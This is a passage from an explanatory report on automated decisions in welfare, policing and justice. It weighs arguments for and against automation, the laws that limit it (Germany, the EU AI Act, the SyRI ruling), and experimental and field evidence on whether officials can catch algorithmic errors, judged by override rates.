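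The Green Party (2026) objected that software can't judge what a family needs in a given week or whether a rule fits the family's situation, and pointed to Robodebt. The Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the ministry writes its own standard and decides which cases are straightforward. The organisation wants no automated decisions on disability payments until the Law Commission has reviewed automated government decisions and Parliament has put the resulting safeguards into law. Parliament passed the bill under urgency, without public submissions.

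CCS Disability Action also argues that a measure designed to save money is bound to affect who gets paid. That seems right, but stopping a payment saves the same amount whether the person is no longer entitled or is entitled but never opened the letter. To tell the two groups apart, the ministry would have to contact a sample of people who didn't respond and check their cases.

In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts*, an August 2026 statement, the Public Service Association reported that an earlier law change had led to wrongly suspended payments. The union blames haste and job cuts, and expects more automation with fewer staff to make things worse. But the union also says that people processed those cases, so a supporter of automation could cite the same episode as an argument for it.

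### The case for not automating

The opposite view starts from decisions that depend on unrecorded circumstances. CCS Disability Action describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop the ministry from sending automated notices about job opportunities to his wife, who has young-onset dementia. Any official who read the file would have seen that she wasn't going to recover. A programmer could add an exception for dementia, but fluctuating conditions would be harder to cover because what people can do changes from week to week.

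Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to waive a debt. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague legal term applies to the facts. Under this rule, software could add up the café worker's earnings but couldn't decide whether to be lenient with her. The German social code has a separate rule for benefits, which lets software decide a case when nothing about it calls for an official.

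Similar limits exist elsewhere. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reports that Catalonia and Andalusia allow full automation only for decisions without discretion, and that Estonia's automated decisions don't involve discretionary powers either.

The line has some weaknesses. A calculation can leave no room for discretion and still be wrong, as Robodebt's was, though the German requirement for legal permission might have prevented that. The rule covers only full automation, so an agency can use a risk score if an official makes the final decision. A legislature can also remove the discretion. New Zealand used to let officials choose whether to keep an 18-year-old on a caregiver's benefit. Its new law replaced that choice with fixed conditions, which made the decision easier to automate and left officials less room for leniency.

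Other objections concern whom governments choose to investigate. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several agencies, including data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A foundation matched the records under pseudonyms and ran a risk model. Government analysts then examined the people the model flagged and sent reports to the agencies, which could investigate. Nobody told people they were the subject of a report. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, told the court in the SyRI case that this placed whole neighbourhoods under suspicion.

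In *NJCM v State of the Netherlands* (2020), the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying people could use them to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't verify how the system worked, and people had no practical way to defend themselves. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate against people on low incomes or from migrant backgrounds. The government didn't appeal.

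Opponents of automation got SyRI stopped and often cite it as a victory, but the court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. It objected to the secrecy and the weak safeguards, so a government could read the judgment as a guide to building a lawful version. Those who oppose such systems altogether see this as the problem with safeguards. SyRI already had human analysts, limits on how long agencies could keep reports, and legislation that Parliament had approved. More safeguards of this kind might have made it lawful without changing which neighbourhoods it searched. Green likewise argues that human oversight can make bad systems look legitimate.

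Article 5 of the EU AI Act goes further and bans some uses outright. The bans have applied since February 2025, and several affect public bodies:

- AI that scores people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion. A welfare office couldn't use AI to cut someone's benefit because of a score based on her neighbours' complaints about noise.
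- AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts directly linked to a crime.
- Live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.
- AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

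These bans do not cover most benefits software. A fraud model that uses earnings records to find overpayments would normally be high-risk rather than prohibited, and the Act would regulate it with the usual safeguards. The ban on predicting crime also allows more where a human assessment comes first. Article 5 therefore offers little support for the view that governments shouldn't score poor people for fraud at all.

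### What benefit recipients think

Both sides claim to speak for welfare claimants. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three surveys of claimants and people who don't claim benefits, with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

The first survey covered 987 Americans, about a fifth of them claimants. Participants compared an official who takes eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5 to 30 per cent more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, each week saved made up for about 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful rejections. Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than other people's.

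The second survey asked 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them claimants, how they felt about using AI for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. A week saved made up for about 5 percentage points of lost accuracy, and claimants were again less willing to use the AI, by 5.7 points. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as the official, the average rating was 45.4, a slight preference for the official.

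The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to an official if the AI rejected them. These participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences, so an agency can't expect to win people over just by promising an appeal. The survey measured preferences, not whether an appeal would get claimants their money back, so it doesn't show that appeals are useless.

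In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave accuracy nearly as much. This is a problem for supporters of automation, who tend to present speed as the main benefit to claimants. Non-claimants also consistently overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, and in Britain they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

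Still, the groups in the first two surveys differed by only about 6 points out of 100. None of the surveys included software that made fewer mistakes than officials, which is the case Coglianese and Lehr have in mind.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of automation can fairly ask what their opponents would do instead. If software doesn't decide a benefit claim, an official must, and the official may be slower and more prejudiced. This argument is weaker for fraud detection, because nobody had to search those Dutch neighbourhoods for suspects. The alternative to SyRI could have been random checks or fewer checks.

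The two sides are also often thinking of different decisions. New Zealand's ministry defends automation by pointing to a heating payment that software grants to 900,000 people, while its critics worry about software stopping someone's income. A government could let software approve payments but require an official to decide before one is suspended or refused. That would keep the saving of 600 staff and give people a human decision when they have most to lose. It would cost more than New Zealand's present law, because officials would have to check every case where someone didn't reply, and some people who were no longer entitled would be paid for longer.

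Beyond that, much of the disagreement between these two views and the three safeguard positions comes down to questions of fact.

| Question | A yes favours | A no favours |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software make fewer harmful mistakes than officials do? | Automating more | Keeping the decision with officials |
| Do officials who check its results correct more harm than they add? | Requiring an official to decide | Removing the check, or the system |
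| Do wrongly treated people manage to challenge decisions, and do agencies then fix the cause? | Relying on challenge | Stopping errors before use, or not automating |
| Do assessments lead agencies to change or drop bad systems? | Requiring assessment first | Outside limits on what agencies may automate |
| Would governments give up bad systems if they couldn't promise safeguards? | Banning more uses | Keeping even imperfect safeguards |

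The answers may differ between systems. A check that adds nothing to decisions about heating payments might be essential for disability claims. Some people would oppose SyRI even if it had been right about everyone it flagged, because they think the state needs a reason to suspect a particular household before searching its records.

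## Can people catch a system's mistakes? Evidence from experiments

In a working agency, often nobody knows which decisions were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by establishing the right answers beforehand. They show participants a mixture of right and wrong outputs and record which ones the participants reject.

### How to tell whether a check is useful

Suppose software produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 900 are right. Two officials, Anna and Ben, each check all 1,000. When either of them rejects an output, the opposite answer replaces it.

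| | Anna accepts | Anna rejects | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 right outputs | 810 | 90 | 860 | 40 |
| 100 wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Anna and Ben both agree with the software 90 per cent of the time, so an agency that looks only at override rates can't tell them apart. But Anna rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, one in ten, which leaves 820 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with 900 if the agency had used the software alone. Ben rejects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and about 4 per cent of the right ones, which leaves 920 correct.

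An official shows skill only by rejecting wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones, and even a skilled official can reduce the number of correct decisions. In an earlier example, an official corrected 20 of 50 wrong outputs and wrongly overturned 30 of 950 right ones. She was nearly 13 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, but the number of correct decisions fell from 950 to 940. Because there were 19 right outputs for every wrong one, she needed to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one to increase that number. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't.

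This test gets harder to pass as the software improves, and an official can pass it without any skill if the software is bad enough. In the benefits example, 73 per cent of flags are wrong, so the software gets 27 per cent of the flagged cases right. An official who tossed a coin over each flag would get about half right, and one who cleared everyone would get 73 per cent right.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot

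*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring this directly. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of food stamps, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers commonly make, and had programme auditors verify the answers.

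A control group of 31 caseworkers worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each of the 45 questions. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and made between 0 and 21 of them wrong.

Unaided caseworkers answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on average, and those with suggestions answered 70 per cent correctly. Even the group with the worst chatbots did 8 percentage points better than the unaided group. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38 per cent right unaided, 73 per cent after a right suggestion and 18.5 per cent after a wrong one. The drop was steepest on easy questions, from 75 per cent unaided to 30 per cent after a wrong suggestion. Many caseworkers could evidently answer these questions but followed the wrong suggestion.

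These figures allow a rough version of the test above. On these questions, the caseworkers were more likely to reject a right suggestion than to correct a wrong one. They chose something else 27 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and found the right answer only 18.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The second figure leaves out cases where they replaced one wrong answer with another, which would not have helped the client.

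The caseworkers also had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They didn't follow accurate chatbots significantly more than inaccurate ones, and years of experience made little difference. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored just 65 per cent. The same people trusted bad advice too much and good advice too little, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the two apart.

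### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also played a trust game in which each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

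The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Adding these two factors raised measured accuracy from about 85 per cent to over 91 per cent, but the generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

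That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They earned more if their applicants did well. Of these, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so they could see what a recommendation was based on. The researchers also told them whether relying on the model they were given might lead them to discriminate.

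Even when the model rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals followed it only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account and shows what they lost by choosing this way. The lending figures are the average repayment on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are the average number of sums solved.

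| Task and model | Professionals deciding alone | Professionals with the model | Following the model every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without the models' recommendations, the professionals chose applicants no better than random selection would have, and the recommendations didn't improve their choices. They rejected nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, but they didn't reject discriminatory advice more often than other advice. A manager who saw only the override rate could therefore have overestimated how well they were supervising the models.

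The models had little influence on any one choice but changed the overall pattern. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used a fair model and, according to the 2024 paper, turned into discrimination against women when they used a generic one. The 2025 report states more cautiously that generic models reduced bias against men overall and reversed it among male professionals. Generic models also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair models ignored nationality, but German professionals who used them still favoured Germans. Personal preferences affected choices about as much with a model as without one.

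Professionals who used a discriminatory model rated it as fair as others rated the fair model, despite what the researchers had told them. Those who said they relied on the model did not follow it more than those who didn't. An agency therefore won't learn much about how well its supervision works by asking the supervisors.

Thirteen of the professionals agreed to be interviewed, and some also joined group workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they were better than a model at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, and doubted that software could grade an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact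 of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, Joint Research Centre, 2025) therefore recommends monitoring the results of assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment didn't test either measure.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to public officials. Recruiters don't learn from their work how to predict who will be quick at arithmetic, so their random-looking choices may be partly a product of the task. They also picked the better of two strangers and were paid according to how those strangers performed, whereas a benefits official applies a statute to one person's file and may have to defend her reasons to a tribunal. But choosing whom to investigate for fraud is fairly similar to choosing whom to lend to, and I would not expect civil servants to be more willing than bankers to defy their employer.

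 What the experiment does establish is that professional experience and an honest warning weren't enough to make people reject discriminatory advice.

### Advice that confirms a belief

People may follow a bad recommendation because a computer produced it, or because it agrees with what they already thought. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tried to separate these explanations in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If people trust software too much, they should follow the algorithm more than the expert.

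In an experiment with 605 citizens, participants were not significantly more likely to follow advice about teachers from an algorithm than from an expert. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This pattern did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice.

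The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have been trying to appear unbiased in a survey about ethnicity, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

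The absence of automation bias means only that people didn't trust an algorithm more than an expert, and they may still have trusted both too much.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, similarly found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition and did not blindly trust the rest. This is reassuring when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it also keeps an officer's prejudice in place when the system is fair.

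These results seem to conflict with the chatbot experiment, where wrong suggestions led people to miss answers they could have found alone. Confidence may explain part of the difference. Police officers have firm intuitions about police work, whereas only 4 per cent of the Los Angeles caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. A benefits official could behave either way, depending on whether she thinks she understands the case.

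### Scores that change the decision

Ben Green, whose survey of oversight policies came up earlier, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments on how people use risk scores, beginning with *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They paid members of the public for accurate predictions of how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them a model's prediction. Such scores can improve people's predictions, but when people depart from a score they usually make the prediction worse. Green and Chen also found racial bias in how participants responded to the scores.

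In a later experiment, described in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes* (2021), Green and Chen tested whether a risk score affects more than the decision-maker's prediction. The paper divides a decision into two steps, estimating the risk and then weighing it against other things, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor family's need for a loan. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate but does not change how the risk is weighed.

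Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing his court date, and an accurate score persuades her that the chance is 20 per cent. The lower estimate would make her more willing to release him. But seeing a risk figure for every defendant might also make her less willing to release anyone at 20 per cent. Comparing decisions made with and without a score wouldn't isolate this second effect, so Green and Chen compared decisions about people whom participants considered equally risky.

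In an online experiment, 2,140 Americans completed two simulated tasks, one on pretrial release and one on government loans for home improvements. Seeing risk scores made their predictions more accurate in both tasks, but it also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. In the release task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. The effect on detention is small, but a government would normally expect to debate an 8.3 per cent cut in loans before making it.

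To catch this, the agency would have to compare how its staff decide similar cases before and after they receive the scores. An official can't catch it by looking for wrong outputs, because every score may be accurate.

The participants were laypeople, and Green and Chen accept that practitioners' knowledge and professional identity change how they respond. But they think the results may still apply to practitioners. Judges share many of the public's cognitive biases, and finance professionals show some of them more strongly than laypeople do. Green and Chen's earlier laboratory findings also resembled what other researchers had seen when real judges used risk scores.

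### Which remedies help

Regulators recommend giving officials explanations, training and feedback on accuracy, asking them to make their own judgement before they see the system's output, and planting errors for them to catch. The experiments support some of these measures more strongly than others.

Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, every recommendation came with a breakdown by characteristic, and the professionals still didn't reject discriminatory advice more often. (Since no group saw recommendations without the breakdown, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse.)

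*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of language models, had more encouraging results. Participants made a guess, then saw a model's answer and could change their minds. Some also saw the model's arguments. Participants moved towards the model less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the questions the model got wrong, those who saw its arguments did better than those who saw only its answer. This is the clearest improvement in catching errors among the remedies here, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy didn't improve. An agency would need to check that showing officials the arguments doesn't also lead them to reject right answers.

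Everyone in that study guessed first, so it can't show how much guessing first helped. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a risk score, including adding an explanation, asking participants to make a prediction before seeing the score, and giving feedback on the outcome. Some arrangements improved predictions, but participants could not judge the model's accuracy under any arrangement, or rely on the model more when it performed better. Asking officials to make their own judgement first might therefore improve an agency's decisions without enabling those officials to recognise a bad score.

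Telling people how accurate a system is has a similar limitation, because someone who knows that it is right 90 per cent of the time still doesn't know which tenth of its answers to reject. Gosciak and colleagues suggest it as a way to get caseworkers to trust good chatbots. They also suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that caseworkers can check the answer against the rule. This seems more promising for detecting errors, but checking takes time and motivation, and the researchers were still testing the idea. They are more doubtful about warnings, which have had little success in earlier research and may make people distrust accurate answers too.

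The evidence on training mostly concerns prejudice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, designed to detect subconscious bias. Taking such a test might make an official less likely to accept a recommendation because it fits a stereotype, but it wouldn't help her notice that the software had divided a student's annual earnings by 26.

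Gosciak and colleagues in effect planted up to 21 errors per caseworker, so they could tell good rejections from bad. An agency could plant errors in copies of closed cases and fill in a table like Anna and Ben's for its own staff. It would need to include correct outputs as well, because an official who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The chatbot experiment doesn't show whether officials become more vigilant once they know that some errors are planted.

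How an agency organises the work may limit all of these remedies. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on answers of that kind, or on borderline marks. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. If a benefits agency concentrated on likely mistakes, some claims would get no real check.

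### What the laboratory leaves out

No one in these experiments lost their home because of a wrong answer, so officials making real decisions may take more care. But they also have targets, managers and a reason to avoid decisions they might have to defend. More than a third of the Los Angeles caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job.

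The experiments were also short. A caseworker who answers 45 questions in one sitting has no time to learn how a system usually behaves, or to grow bored with it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week Los Angeles pilot of a caseworker chatbot, during which use tended to decline. Errors were common in much of the laboratory work, too. An official who sees one wrong output a month may be much less alert than a participant who sees one every few minutes.

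The most important difference may be the information available. The caseworkers weren't supposed to look anything up, and the recruiters and bankers couldn't telephone an applicant. They were much closer to the official with three minutes and a red score than to the one who opens the file and rings the café, so the experiments are a poor guide to what a well-equipped official could do. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial in which child-protection workers were given an algorithm's predictions while they decided which cases to investigate. The workers didn't follow the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent.

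Finally, an experimenter can only score decisions that have a right answer. Food-stamp rules usually provide one, but a phrase like "severe hardship" often doesn't. If two officials disagree about whether to waive a small debt for a woman whose father has just died, the experimenter has no correct answer to score them against.

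## What happens when officials supervise real systems

The usual evidence on how officials supervise systems outside the laboratory is the override rate, the share of results that officials change. In three European systems, it ranged from about one in 170 to one in 20.

### Three systems that officials seldom overruled

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and picked answers from a fixed list. The software gave points for these answers and for facts already on file, and the total determined the profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third profile, about one in three of the unemployed, were offered almost nothing and couldn't appeal.

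Counsellors were free to change a profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half of counsellors had never changed one. The rate later rose but stayed below 4 per cent.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message on the screen warned that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 each had 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. The software filled in 8 of the 24 answers, which left the counsellor less than 20 seconds for each of the other 16. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also gives lack of time as the main reason for the low rate, and adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned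 a change.

The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also adjust the answers to get the result they wanted, which the log would not show as an override. Homelessness, for example, wasn't on the list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to take a job. One counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" when the person's only problem was having no address. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff worked around the system like this without openly correcting it.

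Even a careful counsellor with plenty of time would have struggled to say which profile was correct. The ministry had tuned the scoring to place about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent, which by its own estimate affected hundreds of thousands of people whose circumstances had not changed. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified what data the system could use.

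Catalonia's RisCanvi rates prisoners on five risks, including violent reoffending and breaking the terms of their sentence, for instance by not returning from leave. Prison staff normally repeat the assessment every six months, using 10 risk factors in a short version or 43 in a full one. About 100 officials called validators then decide whether the resulting risk level is right. Prisons use RisCanvi to help decide on leave, transfers and parole. A Catalan justice official says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases. The Spanish magazine Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reports that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,870 times.

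The validators don't seem to have been as rushed as the Polish counsellors. The official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), covers about 175,000 short and full assessments from 2010 to 2021, or roughly three a week for each of 100 validators. The pressure is greater at the next stage, where boards decide on leave and security classification. In 2023 they made about 45,400 such decisions, more than 870 a week across all Catalan prisons. With that many files, boards may well rely on the risk level without looking much further.

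Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software produces a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. The auditing organisation Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95 per cent of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so they could correct the software only when it had underestimated the risk.

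A rating that is too low is the more dangerous error here. Telos cites a 2024 New York Times investigation that counted 247 women killed after an assessment with VioGén, 55 of whom had been rated at low risk. The magazine goes too far in blaming the software for all 247 deaths, because some of the women had been rated at higher risk, and even an excellent system would give a low rating to some women who are later killed. But officers seldom raised the rating, even though an officer who knows that a frightened woman has left something out of her answers is the obvious person to do so.

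### What a low override rate means

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrongful. Its software flags 80 per cent of the wrongful claims and 10 per cent of the legitimate ones. That makes 160 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 86 per cent of the 1,140 flags are wrong. If officials override 5 per cent of the flags, or 57 cases, 923 false flags remain even if every override is right.

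| Share of flags overridden | Overrides | Fewest false flags left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58% | 7 | 973 |
| 3.2% | 36 | 944 |
| 5% | 57 | 923 |
| 50% | 570 | 410 |
| 86% | 980 | 0 |

The first two rows use the Polish and Catalan rates, but those rates are shares of all results, including the many that nobody had reason to change. At 3.2 per cent of all 10,000 claims, officials would make 320 overrides. If they used all of them to clear false flags, 660 false flags would remain instead of 944. When an agency publishes only one combined rate, readers therefore cannot tell whether its officials reject 3 per cent of flags or 28 per cent.

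A low override rate is fine if the software is seldom wrong. If 1,100 of the 1,140 flags were correct, officials who made no mistakes would override only 40 of them, or 3.5 per cent. A low rate also matters less if a flag leads only to a phone call, because an official who rings the café and closes the case may never record an override. The agency should then look at how many people lose money after the call.

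Officials may also have nothing useful to add. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi for years, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, more overrides could keep more people in prison without making anyone safer.

RisCanvi also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a mistake. In Dribia Data Research's figures, the full version gave a high rating for violent reoffending to 28 per cent of the people who later reoffended violently and 10 per cent of those who didn't. About 7 per cent of the released prisoners in the data reoffended violently. Out of 1,000 such prisoners, about 112 would get a high rating, and 93 of those would not reoffend violently. A prisoner with a high rating would still be more than twice as likely to reoffend violently as the average prisoner, so a validator who agreed with the rating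 might have been right. The prison might offer the 93 who would not reoffend violently a place on a treatment programme, or it might refuse them leave.

Even careful validators can't see some faults. Dribia Data Research found that, of the prisoners who later broke the terms of their sentence, the short version had rated none as high risk for doing so. Such breaches followed fewer than 1 per cent of assessments, so a validator who checks three a week would hardly notice the failure. Finding it takes outcome data from thousands of cases, and the prison service had not been recording outcomes systematically.

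An official's power to overrule a system can be worth having even if she rarely uses it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines RisCanvi, cites research by Portela and colleagues in which risk assessments were most accurate when they followed a set structure and trained professionals could overrule the model.

### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

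The best evidence that supervision can work in a real agency comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, the fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

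In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. They found that screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where the county required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception.

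The screeners were more like Ben in the last section than Anna, and they had information the model lacked. They heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's records. A screener who had just read about three earlier investigations would find a low score odd.

The study does not establish that screeners who departed from a wrong score made the right decision about the child, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with corrected ones, which are still only predictions. The fault also produced errors that screeners could detect from the case file. Someone reading one file at a time might not notice that a model was consistently too harsh on poor families.

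Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on that kind of error too. They analysed four years of Allegheny decisions and found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners changed the overall pattern of results, whereas the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment failed to improve theirs. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, because the right gap is unknown.

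### Judges who overruled an algorithm

Judges have also had information that an algorithm lacked, with much worse results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could override it. As in the New York bail study, nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the economists could estimate this from the cases of the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people.

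Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them would have done at least as well by choosing at random which cases to override. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

An average for all the judges would have hidden this difference. A court that removed the power to override would probably improve its decisions overall, but would lose the contribution of its best judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant facts about a defendant that the algorithm didn't have, while the others were more inclined to overreact to dramatic events. Every judge heard the lawyers and saw the defendant, so having extra information was not enough without knowing which parts of it were predictive.

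Judges get poor feedback for learning this. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, she will probably hear about it, but if she jails someone who would have come back to court as promised, she never finds out. Experience may therefore make her more cautious without making her better at judging risk.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improves a judge's decisions. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool that rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The court gave the judge the assessment in a random half of cases, and the judge had the other case papers in every case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed early data from just under 1,900 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They found that providing the assessment had little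 overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

Several of the same researchers later found, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), that the assessment's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. But decisions that followed the assessment mechanically would generally have been worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the score.

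Human judgement improved decisions in Wisconsin and mostly worsened them in the other city. The two studies used different tools and measures, and the Wisconsin trial covered a single county, whose judge may have resembled the better 10 per cent. A benefits agency cannot learn from either result whether its own officials improve on its software, but it can find out as the Wisconsin trial did, by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results.

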